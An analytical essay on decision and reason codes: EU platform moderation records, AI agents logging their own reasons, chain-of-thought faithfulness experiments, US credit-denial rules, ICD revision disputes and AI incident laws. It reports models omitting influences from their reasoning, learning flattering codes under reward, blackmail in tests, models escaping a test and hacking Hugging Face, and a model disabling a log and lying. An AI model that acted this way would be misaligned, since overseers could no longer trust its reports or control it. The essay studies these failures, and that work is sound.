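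Legal caution is a good explanation for the 99.8%. A platform that relies on its own terms doesn't have to interpret laws that differ between member states. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content under their terms even when it also breaks the law. Platforms can mark such cases in an optional field, but of the eight that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Snapchat did so systematically, for 28.9% of its decisions under its own terms. The ground field therefore understates how much of the removed content was illegal.

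Platforms could also choose vague wording out of caution, because a specific reason gives the user something to dispute. The law requires statements to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, so a regulator may find it hard to prove that a vague statement breaks the rules. None of these studies had access to platforms' internal discussions, so it is not known whether platforms reason this way.

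Privacy limits what a platform can say in a public statement. For example, it can't quote an insulting message that names somebody. But it can still link to its own terms or say which permissions a browser extension misused. Privacy also doesn't explain why the Commission gave the database no field for how to appeal, although the law requires that information in the user's own copy. Some users may therefore receive much better explanations than the public versions suggest.

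Low effort seems to best explain the stock text. The link to the rule takes almost no work to fill in, and platforms left it empty. Even a large marketplace can give specific reasons. AliExpress, for example, told sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. Another of Brandes's 25 statements includes an admission that the content date was copied from the decision date so that the upload would go through. When a form rejects blanks but nobody reads the entries, people will learn to enter whatever the form accepts, by hand or by program.

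Companies could once reasonably say that specific explanations cost too much to write. In November 2023 the largest platforms submitted about 13 million statements a day, far too many for people to write individually. A language model could now write them for about $13,000 a day across all the platforms, assuming 1,000 tokens to read each case and write the explanation, at the price used earlier of one dollar per million tokens. The statements would be more specific but not necessarily more truthful. If one program removes a post and another then writes a plausible reason for it, the record will look adequate but may be false. Brandes notes that American courts distrust reasons an agency supplies after its decision, and for that reason wants the record made when the decision is issued.

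A regulator could catch much of the filler with little effort by searching for text that one platform repeats across very different decisions. Brandes used this method on the example records for his own format and found that they gave the same generic way to challenge a decision, whether it concerned a disputed label or a software package. People would still have to read a sample, because some repeated text is legitimate.

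### What the database has made possible

Before 2023, outsiders mostly had totals covering six months or more. They can now download individual decisions as daily files, and the European Commission provides a search interface for researchers. It also publishes free software for analysing the data, which helps because the daily files already took up 4.1 terabytes in October 2024, according to its *DSA Transparency database tools*.

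Google Shopping and Amazon together submitted 63% of the statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined. The amount of moderation outside social media was an early surprise, because most public debate had been about networks such as Facebook.

Researchers can also use these records to check what companies say about their conduct. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from eight platforms in the eight months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Several platforms had described special measures for the elections, but the reported pattern of moderation did not change meaningfully. Either the measures had little effect on moderation or the fields in the records were too coarse to show it.

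The dates in each statement make it possible to measure delays, which totals did not, but the results need careful interpretation. Kaushal and colleagues report that platforms took an average of 458 days to act on content posted before the database opened and 3.9 days on content posted afterwards, and suggest that moderation may have become faster. Most of the difference could be an artefact, because content posted after the database opened on 25 September 2023 was at most about two months old when the sample ended on 28 November, while older content could have been online for years before platforms acted.

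The comparison with transparency reports may be the most useful result for other kinds of decision records. Because the platforms had to count the same decisions twice, the comparison revealed gaps of millions of decisions without anyone reading the posts. An insurer's supervisor could similarly compare the number of coded denials with the number of denial letters sent and claims closed without payment. The check works best if the second count comes from a department with no interest in making the first one look good.

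## When a model reports its own reasons and values in fixed codes

Counting denial letters can reveal missing records, but it can't show whether the code in a record gives the real reason for the denial, which is the main worry when the claims agent writes its own record.

A clinical coder at least describes something that stays put. A false code may lead people to treat a patient wrongly, but the disease doesn't respond to it. An AI agent produces both the decision and the code, and its developer can use either to train it further. Four things can then go wrong:

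- The agent decides on one ground and logs another that sounds plausible.
- The developer rewards certain codes, and the agent learns to log them without deciding any better.
- Having to choose from a fixed list changes the decision.
- A later model learns from the logged codes and starts to decide in ways that fit them.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. The reasoning must be sufficient, so that it determines the answer. It must also be necessary, which rules out cases where the model got the answer straight from the prompt and added the reasoning afterwards. A logged code can easily be sufficient without being necessary.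 "Corrosion on the invoice" would justify denying the kitchen-floor claim, but the agent might have denied it for another reason.

The usual experiment is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

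| Hint | Switches | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Data tags in the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose this answer earlier | 650 | 35.5% |

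Models were much more open about rule-breaking than about social pressure. If that carries over to insurance, the agent will probably mention a suspicious invoice, but it may not mention that a claims handler had written "looks gradual to me" in the file.

The lowest figure is probably too low, because models sometimes change an answer by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. When Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, models switched answers 186 times in the same number of runs. If about 186 of the 650 switches in the last row were also due to chance, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in roughly half of the switches the hint caused, instead of a third. Chance matters much less for the hints that changed thousands of answers.

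The results also vary between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explains almost none of the difference. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found 39% for the same model in the 2025 experiment that Young extended. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. Newer models may do better again, but an insurer can't assume that a rate measured on one model with one kind of hint applies to its own agent.

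For coded records, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer may matter more. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to pick an option, not to list what had influenced them. Either way, a reason code is normally part of the final output, so the record form should ask directly about outside opinions and earlier decisions. Nobody in this experiment asked the models directly, so we don't yet know how well that would work.

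Even the reasoning text may not explain the decision, because a model may write much of it after choosing an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning for it.

### How American lenders must explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have long required American lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the rule, interprets this to mean that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

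With a traditional scorecard, the lender can calculate the reasons. Suppose a rejected applicant scores 10 of 40 points for income and 35 of 50 for credit history. Compared with the maximum scores, the applicant falls short by 30 points on income and 15 on credit history, so income is the principal reason. But if a typical successful applicant scores 20 and 48, the shortfalls are 10 and 13, and credit history comes first. Even when the formula is transparent, the principal reason depends on which scores the lender uses for comparison. A language model that reads the whole application doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender can't calculate its reasons this way.

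Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. Under CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, if the listed reasons are not the ones the lender used, ticking the closest one does not satisfy the law.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two policy statements. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms owe specific reasons even if they don't understand their own model. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the checklist. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believed that profession predicted future income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably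 be too vague. The circular says the lender should change the form or tick "other" and explain.

In Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), industry lawyers complained that the agency wanted more detail than its own form contained, and more for unusual data than for ordinary credit-bureau data. The complaint is accurate, but the difference is justified. An applicant can tell roughly what the lender looked at from "income insufficient", but would not guess from "purchasing history" that the problem was a visit to a pawnshop.

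The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, checked on 24 August 2026, still contained the warning about the closest factor. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). But the main changes listed in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* concern discrimination, such as removing liability for rules that merely have unequal effects, not the duty to give reasons.

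One conflicting report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restates the duty for AI models. This may be a mix-up, because the number and content closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

Others want to go further than the CFPB did. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors. Such a list is easier to verify than a reason because software can log the data reliably, but an applicant who receives 300 data points still won't know which one mattered. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets wants a guaranteed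 explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. That guarantee would not help much if lenders could meet it with whatever plausible explanation the model wrote.

### When reward depends on the code

Suppose the developer subtracts a point in training whenever the claims agent logs "decided on weak evidence". The agent can avoid the penalty by finding better evidence or by logging a different code. Logging a different code is far easier, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A hospital that upcodes risks an audit and a fine, but a model in training faces no such risk unless the developer builds one in.

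In a related experiment that Young recounts, Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them rely more on planted hints, but the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answers, so models can leave out an embarrassing reason even when nobody penalizes them for stating it. Penalizing misconduct that appears in visible reasoning can teach a model to hide the misconduct and continue it.

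OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. OpenAI's alignment blog compares this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, analyses its answer and reports what it was uncertain about.

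An invented example shows why this might work. A model earns 10 points by cheating on a task, and another 5 if the grader accepts its report of what it did as honest. If the grader always accepts a true confession and accepts a false denial half the time, the model earns 15 points by confessing and an average of 12.5 by denying. Confessing earns more on average as long as the grader accepts true reports more often than false ones.

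OpenAI reports that confessions made misbehaviour significantly more visible in tests designed to provoke it. The method seems better suited to reporting broken rules than to reporting reasons. If the insurer told the agent to read the plumber's invoice and it never opened the file, a grader can check the agent's confession against the trace. But the grader has nothing to check against when the agent says it relied more on the invoice than the photographs, so a plausible false account may earn as much reward as a true one.

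### Whether a fixed list changes the decision

A record form can affect a decision if the agent has to fill it in before deciding. Suppose the form requires a reason code before the outcome but has no code for "cause of leak unclear". An agent that would otherwise have escalated the claim may enter "gradual leak" because it has to choose a code, then deny the claim to match. This can happen because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an early code can influence everything that follows.

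Research on output formats gives mixed support for this. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in a strict format such as JSON, which has named fields. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a list, a strict format sometimes helped. The order of the fields caused part of the drop in reasoning performance. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer.

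Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, reran the reasoning tasks on one of the models with better-matched prompts. The loss disappeared, and structured answers did slightly better than unstructured ones. Kurt's employer has an interest in that result, but his explanation is convincing because it identifies faults in the original prompts. Both studies used 2024 models and problems with known answers, such as school mathematics, and neither measured whether a list of reasons changes a judgement about a claim.

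The insurer can reduce the risk by having the agent reason freely, decide, and then choose a code. It can also measure the form's effect by running 1,000 old claims twice without the form and once with it. If the two runs without the form differ on 3% of claims, and the run with the form differs from them on 8%, the form is probably changing some decisions. At the claim length and token price assumed earlier, the test costs about $15.

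### When later models learn from the records

Classifications can change the people they describe, which the philosopher Ian Hacking (2007) called the looping effect. Multiple personality disorder is a standard example. Patients with this diagnosis often come to show the traits associated with it, which then seem to confirm the diagnosis (Drabek 2010). Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* reports that doctors had identified hundreds or thousands of cases by the late 1980s. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association redefined the condition, and recorded cases fell sharply. Changes in the patients and in what doctors looked for probably both affected these counts, but the counts alone can't separate the two.

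It is debatable whether AI systems can loop in this way. Fellows (2023) argues in *Making Up a Mimic* that AI tools belong to "indifferent kinds", which do not respond to being classified, and that people have designed them to look as if they do. This is partly right, because a model in use doesn't normally change when somebody files a record about it. But the developer may train the next model on those records, and then the classification does affect what it classified. Unlike a person, who can hear a label and reject it, a model has no say in which records the developer chooses.

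Suppose the evidence about some leaks fits two reasons equally well, and the agent logs "poor maintenance" for 60% of them. A model trained on these records may learn the same split. But if the insurer sets it to always give its most likely answer, it will log "poor maintenance" for all of them. The reported number of neglected pipes in this group would rise by two thirds without any change in the pipes.

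No published experiment appears to have tested whether logged reason or value codes change how later models decide. The nearest evidence, from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concerns longer texts. The researchers trained experimental versions of Anthropic's model Claude on fictional stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. Descriptions of how an AI behaves can therefore change a model's behaviour. But those texts explained motives at length, and the researchers wrote them for this purpose with the help of AI. Millions of bare codes might have a much weaker effect, or a different one.

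An agent that can look up its own old records could also be influenced by them without retraining. In Young's experiment, models that were told they had previously chosen a certain answer switched to it in about 11% of runs, some of them by chance. Models acknowledged this hint less often than any other.

### What a logged value could show

Suppose the agent logs the value "honesty" whenever it tells a customer that the age of a leak is uncertain. The insurer may be pleased to see the code on 40% of its denials. The code might mean that a concern for honesty shaped the letter, or only that the letter contains the kind of language people associate with honesty. (Anthropic's list of 3,307 values, too, describes what Claude's replies expressed, not what caused them.)

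Kutasov and colleagues' other experiments suggest how a developer could get good value codes from a model without getting good behaviour. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like their test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included explicit reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

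In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the test as one trained on about 85 million tokens of the earlier data, and it did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its draft to fit the constitution, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

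These results support teaching a model why an action is right, but they come from one company's experiments on its own models and don't show that a model's stated reasons cause its actions. The failure on separate audits is the more useful finding for value codes. If a developer trained an agent on claims like those in the insurer's monthly sample until every record listed "honesty", the agent might do better on that sample but behave much the same elsewhere.

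The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. After training on the constitution, the models answered differently when researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A field labeled "the agent's values" might therefore produce different codes from one labeled "what did you care about here?"

The insurer can at least find out whether the code is related to honest conduct by having a person check 200 letters coded "honesty" and 200 others for false statements. If each group has 10 letters with false statements, the code doesn't help predict honesty. If the coded group has only two and the other group has 10, the code has some predictive value, although the claims in the coded group may have been easier to describe truthfully.

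### How to check a self-reported code

The most direct check, already suggested for other coders, is to remove the plumber's remark about corrosion and run the kitchen-floor claim again. The meaning of the result depends on which code the agent first logged.

| Original code | Decision after the change | What the insurer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Names the remark | The agent now pays | The remark mattered, as the code implied. |
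| Names only the photographs | The agent now pays | The code left out something that mattered. |
| Names the remark | The agent still denies | The remark wasn't needed, or other evidence was enough without it. |
| Names only the photographs | The agent still denies | The result fits the code, but the photographs still need a test of their own. |

If the agent denies the altered claim but still logs "corrosion on the invoice", the code is plainly false. The other cases need more than one run, because the same model can decide the same claim differently each time. If the agent denies the claim in 45 of 50 runs with the remark and 30 of 50 without it, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Testing ten pieces of evidence this way takes 550 runs, including the 50 on the original claim, and costs about $2.75 at the same token price.

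The harder problem is that either of two pieces of evidence may be enough for a decision. If the agent would deny the claim because of either the stains or the corrosion, removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. The insurer could remove pairs instead, but ten pieces of evidence make 45 pairs, and larger combinations are possible too. Editing can also make a file look odd, for example if the description of the old joint's fault is missing from the invoice for a new one. The insurer also can only test influences that it thinks of.

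A second system can code the raw trace without seeing the agent's own code. This should catch cases in which the reasoning mentions a handler's note but the agent's code doesn't. It can't catch an influence that never appears in the trace, and its results depend on what counts as acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to Young's 10,276 switches. A keyword search found acknowledgment in 74.4%, a keyword search backed by a panel of three models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For the hint about the professor's opinion, Young reports agreement between methods as low as a kappa of 0.06. The choice of method also changed how the 12 models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's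 judgement. The insurer should therefore define what counts as relying on a piece of evidence before it compares two agents, and record that definition.

Keeping codes out of the reward removes the most obvious reason for an agent to learn flattering ones. The developer has to be strict about this, because codes can still influence training and selection indirectly. Staff select for good-looking codes if they see the codes when they rate the agent's answers, pick the version whose records look best, or train the next model only on records with approved codes.

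But if a code earns no reward, the agent has no incentive to make it accurate either. A developer could reward the agent when its code matches the results of the input changes, so that the grader wouldn't have to rely on whether the explanation sounds plausible. The agent might then learn to report accurately only the kinds of evidence that the developer tests, so the insurer would need to keep some tests hidden from the developer.

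## Who revises a code set and what they argue about

An agent that reports its reasons accurately still has to choose them from a list that somebody wrote. The home insurer can rewrite its forty denial codes in an afternoon. When hospitals, governments or competing companies share a list, a change that suits one of them can cost another money or damage its reputation, so they need a way to settle disagreements.

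### How ICD changes

In the first half of the twentieth century, government delegates met about every ten years to revise the list of causes of death. Every change made old and new figures harder to compare, so they had a strong reason to leave the list alone. According to the preface to the 1938 revision, which Bowker quotes, the conference gave up many possible improvements to keep the statistics comparable and to spare clerks a change of habits. Early choices therefore tended to last. Bertillon had based his list on the one his Paris office used, and South African doctors pointed out that it under-represented tropical diseases.

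After 1948, WHO's expert committees prepared the revisions and the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted them. From 1996 WHO also issued yearly updates to ICD-10. According to Hong and Zeng, the heads of its collaborating centres, national institutions that help maintain the classification, approved these updates each October.

ICD-11 is more open. Anyone who registers on WHO's website can propose a change, with reasons and references, and others can comment on it. WHO's staff then take advice from one committee on medical science and another on classification and statistics. To decide whether a condition deserves its own category, WHO considers how often it appears in coded data, the medical evidence for it, and whether the detail is useful for death statistics or primary care. It also considers two things that favour old categories over new ones: whether ICD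 already made the distinction, and the need to limit the number of categories that countries must report.

The World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 as a whole in May 2019. A government could object to one category in a speech, but it could hardly reject thousands of others to get rid of it. Committees little known outside the field make most of the substantive decisions before a revision reaches the Assembly.

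Countries can also make their own versions. ICD-10 has more than two dozen, which are allowed to add detail but not to change the meaning of WHO's three- and four-character codes. In the United States, CDC and CMS hold public meetings on proposed codes twice a year and then decide themselves which to adopt. Someone who fails to persuade WHO may therefore still get a more detailed code in their own country's version.

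### How SNOMED CT changes, and who pays

SNOMED International owns the international content of SNOMED CT. Its member countries pay yearly fees that depend on national income, which lets people in those countries use the terminology for free. Elsewhere, hospitals and software companies generally need a paid licence. WHO lets anyone use ICD-11 for free but requires permission to publish altered versions.

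A doctor who finds a concept missing from SNOMED CT usually sends a request to the national release centre, which distributes the system in that country. The centre can refuse the request, add the concept to the country's own extension, or forward it to SNOMED International, whose editors check it against published rules. For example, they reject new concepts that mean "not elsewhere classified", in keeping with Cimino's requirements.

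This route suits a terminology because adding a rare concept rarely takes anything away from other users. It also gives paying countries most of the influence. A doctor in a non-member country has no national centre to take up the request.

Fights over ICD tend to be fiercer, since every case must have one main place and governments publish the totals.

### Homosexuality as a diagnosis

ICD-6 listed homosexuality as a disorder in 1948. So did the first two editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), the code set of the American Psychiatric Association, in 1952 and 1968. American officials used the diagnosis to justify refusing gay people jobs, security clearances and entry to the country, and some doctors tried to change patients' orientation with electric shocks.

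Gay activists disrupted the association's 1970 meeting and later won places on its panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke on one of these panels, wearing a mask and using the name "Dr. H. Anonymous", because he expected to lose his job if colleagues knew he was gay.

The two sides relied on different evidence. The psychoanalyst Irving Bieber had studied gay men in therapy and concluded that their orientation came from disturbed families. But people in therapy usually have problems, whatever their orientation. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in therapy. Experts who saw only their psychological test results could not tell the two groups apart.

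Robert Spitzer, who worked on the American Psychiatric Association's list of mental disorders, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair social functioning. Many gay people had neither problem. The association's board removed homosexuality from the list in December 1973, and opponents forced a referendum of the members. About 58% of those who voted backed the board.

The members were voting partly on what the word "disorder" should mean, which no experiment can decide. Since then, critics have mocked the idea of voting on a scientific question, but a better objection is that some voters made their living treating the condition.

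The removal was also gradual. The DSM kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their sexual orientation until 1987. Under ICD-9, coders were to use the code for homosexuality whether or not they considered it a mental disorder, so both sides could keep using the list. WHO dropped the code with ICD-10, which the Assembly approved on 17 May 1990, but a category for distress about sexual orientation remained until ICD-11.

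### Stroke

A stroke damages the brain because a blood vessel blocks or bursts, so it could reasonably be classified as a disease of the nervous system or of the circulation. ICD-6 and ICD-7 put it under the nervous system, and ICD-8 moved it to the circulation.

The neurologists who advised WHO on ICD-11 wanted stroke back in the nervous-system chapter. The draft followed their advice until 2016, when WHO returned stroke to the circulatory chapter. Raad Shakir, then president of the World Federation of Neurology, and colleagues protested in the *Lancet* that stroke is a brain disease, since its symptoms come from the brain and patients need specialized brain care. The case for the circulatory chapter was that stroke shares causes such as high blood pressure with heart disease, and that moving it would interrupt decades of statistics.

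Both sides agreed on what a stroke is but disagreed about whether to count it under circulatory or neurological disease, which matters because ministries and research funders look at the totals. Circulatory diseases kill roughly 19 million people a year, including about 7 million from stroke. Moving stroke to the neurological category cuts the circulatory total by 37% and makes neurological disease look far deadlier, although the number of deaths stays the same.

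WHO conceded to the neurologists, and the version it released in 2018 has stroke in the nervous-system chapter. The move causes fairly little trouble for everyone else, because stroke still has its own codes and analysts can add it back to the circulatory total when they need the old series.

### Gaming disorder

ICD-11 introduced a diagnosis for people who lose control over their gaming, give it priority over other activities, and keep playing despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair their lives and normally last at least a year.

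In a 2017 paper, more than two dozen researchers led by Espen Aarseth objected to the proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They thought the evidence was poor, that the criteria borrowed too much from gambling and drug addiction, and that heavy gaming might often be a way of coping with another problem, such as depression. They also feared that parents and doctors would treat healthy children as ill. Clinicians who supported the diagnosis replied that patients were already asking for help, and that without a code it was harder to pay for treatment or to study it.

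Trade associations for the games industry also opposed the category. Their members' obvious interest in doing so does not make the researchers' objections wrong. In South Korea, the argument became about jurisdiction. The health ministry supported adding the diagnosis to the national classification, while the culture ministry, which promotes the games industry, opposed it.

WHO kept the category. The American Psychiatric Association had been more cautious in 2013, when it placed a similar diagnosis in a section of the DSM for conditions that need more research. That gave researchers a common definition without declaring the question settled, and it seems the better choice when the evidence is disputed.

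### Old age

ICD-10 has a code for "senility", which many people find insulting. WHO planned to call the corresponding category in ICD-11 "old age". In 2021 specialists in ageing and organizations of older people campaigned against the new title, arguing that it would make age itself look like a disease, encourage doctors to stop looking for treatable illnesses, and hide the real causes of death. Some researchers on the biology of ageing hoped instead that official recognition of ageing as a medical problem would make it easier to fund and approve drugs against it.

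Around the turn of 2022, WHO changed the title to "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". The code, MG2A, stayed the same.

The new title removes the most offensive reading, but the code still doesn't show what people died of. Doctors will go on writing "old age" on death certificates, as one did for Queen Elizabeth II in 2022, and coders need a code for those deaths. In Japan, senility is among the most common recorded causes of death. Better certificates might identify what these people died of.

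### What evidence could settle

In each dispute some questions were open to research, but others concerned money, stigma or authority.

| Dispute | What research could answer | What it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Do gay people who are not patients show more impairment? | Should distress that comes from other people's hostility count as part of a disorder? |
| Stroke | How much would the totals change? | Which specialty should be able to claim the deaths, and how much is an unbroken series worth? |
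| Gaming disorder | Does heavy gaming cause lasting harm, or does it usually follow from another illness? | How much stigma for healthy players is acceptable in return for easier treatment? |
| Old age | How often could the doctor have named a specific disease? | Is the title insulting? |

Experts are the right people to answer the questions in the middle column. They have less claim to those in the last column. For example, older people probably know more than statisticians about whether a title insults them. A committee that treats every question as a matter of evidence may end up deciding by its members' own values. A committee can also make the opposite mistake and judge whether a category is useful by a campaign about its title.

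### Decisions that users stop seeing

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and the sociologist Susan Leigh Star argue that classifications carry moral and political choices that become invisible once people rely on the classifications. A coder who picks a code from a menu sees the available options but not the committee that chose them or the proposals it rejected. The book's most extreme example is apartheid South Africa, where officials' racial classifications determined where people could live and whom they could marry.

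They also describe nurses who drew up a list of nursing tasks so that hospitals would recognize their work. The list made that work easier to defend in budget talks but also easier for managers to monitor. Work they left off the list remained invisible, which could be an advantage or a disadvantage.

In his earlier article, Bowker reported that officials destroyed the records of the negotiations after each ICD revision. Later users could not see the reasons for the choices, and the need for comparable figures made the choices hard to change.

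The usual reply is that a published list is easier to challenge than unwritten judgment. Gay activists could point to the DSM's entry on homosexuality and demand its removal. If each psychiatrist had privately regarded homosexuality as an illness, the activists would have had no single decision to overturn. Similarly, if the insurer's agent treats old pipes as a sign of neglect and no code mentions it, customers have nothing to object to, but they would soon complain about a code called "pipe older than 30 years".

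Both arguments seem right, and together they imply that publishing the list isn't enough. People can challenge a category only if they know it affects them, can find out why it exists, and have somewhere to send an objection. Gay activists at first had nowhere to send theirs, so they had to disrupt meetings.

### What California and New York count as an incident

For developers of the most powerful AI models, legal duties already depend on a few categories. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires them to report a "critical safety incident". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists four kinds:

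- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

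New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues show that these definitions differ from others in use.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
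| New York, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, including breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | None |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | None |

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The models were out of control in the ordinary sense, but the legal category also requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

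The committee's analysis says that legislators added that requirement, which limits certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, as one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Business groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while labour and AI safety groups and the developer Anthropic supported it. A phrase that looked like a technical detail in 2025 helped decide which incidents the state would hear about in 2026, though it isn't certain that the earlier wording would have covered the hack.

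The deception category doesn't require an injury, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. Suppose a model used inside a company switches off a log and tells staff that the log is still running. The company must decide whether this was deception or a mistaken answer, and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable coders could disagree on both questions, and the company that codes the incident first would also have to file the report.

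### Who can change these categories

In California, changing the definition takes an act of the legislature, which the governor can veto. SB 53 provides for a yearly review, but only of which models and developers the law covers. Nobody has a standing duty to review whether "loss of control" is still a useful category. The incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will mostly see anonymized totals and cannot check how companies apply the categories.

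New York gave a regulator more power. An office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could probably explain what counts as deception and give examples, though it presumably can't remove the statute's injury requirement. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will share the cost of administering the act's disclosure duties. A levy fixed by law is safer than voluntary funding because a developer that dislikes a decision can't withdraw its money.

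Accounts differ on why New York softened its bill. The governor said the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) attributed the change to pressure from technology companies and others. Both may be true, since companies that want lighter duties have good reason to complain that the duties are unclear.

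Developers also propose definitions. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover behaviour by a model that could get past another organization's security controls and expose that organization's confidential information. Applying this wording to several cases shows how much it affects what the law would cover. The second case comes from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the third from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, and the last is the invented one above.

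| Case | Reportable under SB 53? | Covered by OpenAI's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Models hack Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Probably |
| An Anthropic model under test files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website | Almost certainly not | Probably not, since the department said its systems were never compromised |
| An agent tries to insert malicious code into an open-source project | Probably not | Unclear, because the code is public but could expose its users' data |
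| A model switches off its developer's log and lies about it | Only if it materially increases catastrophic risk | No, because no third party is involved |

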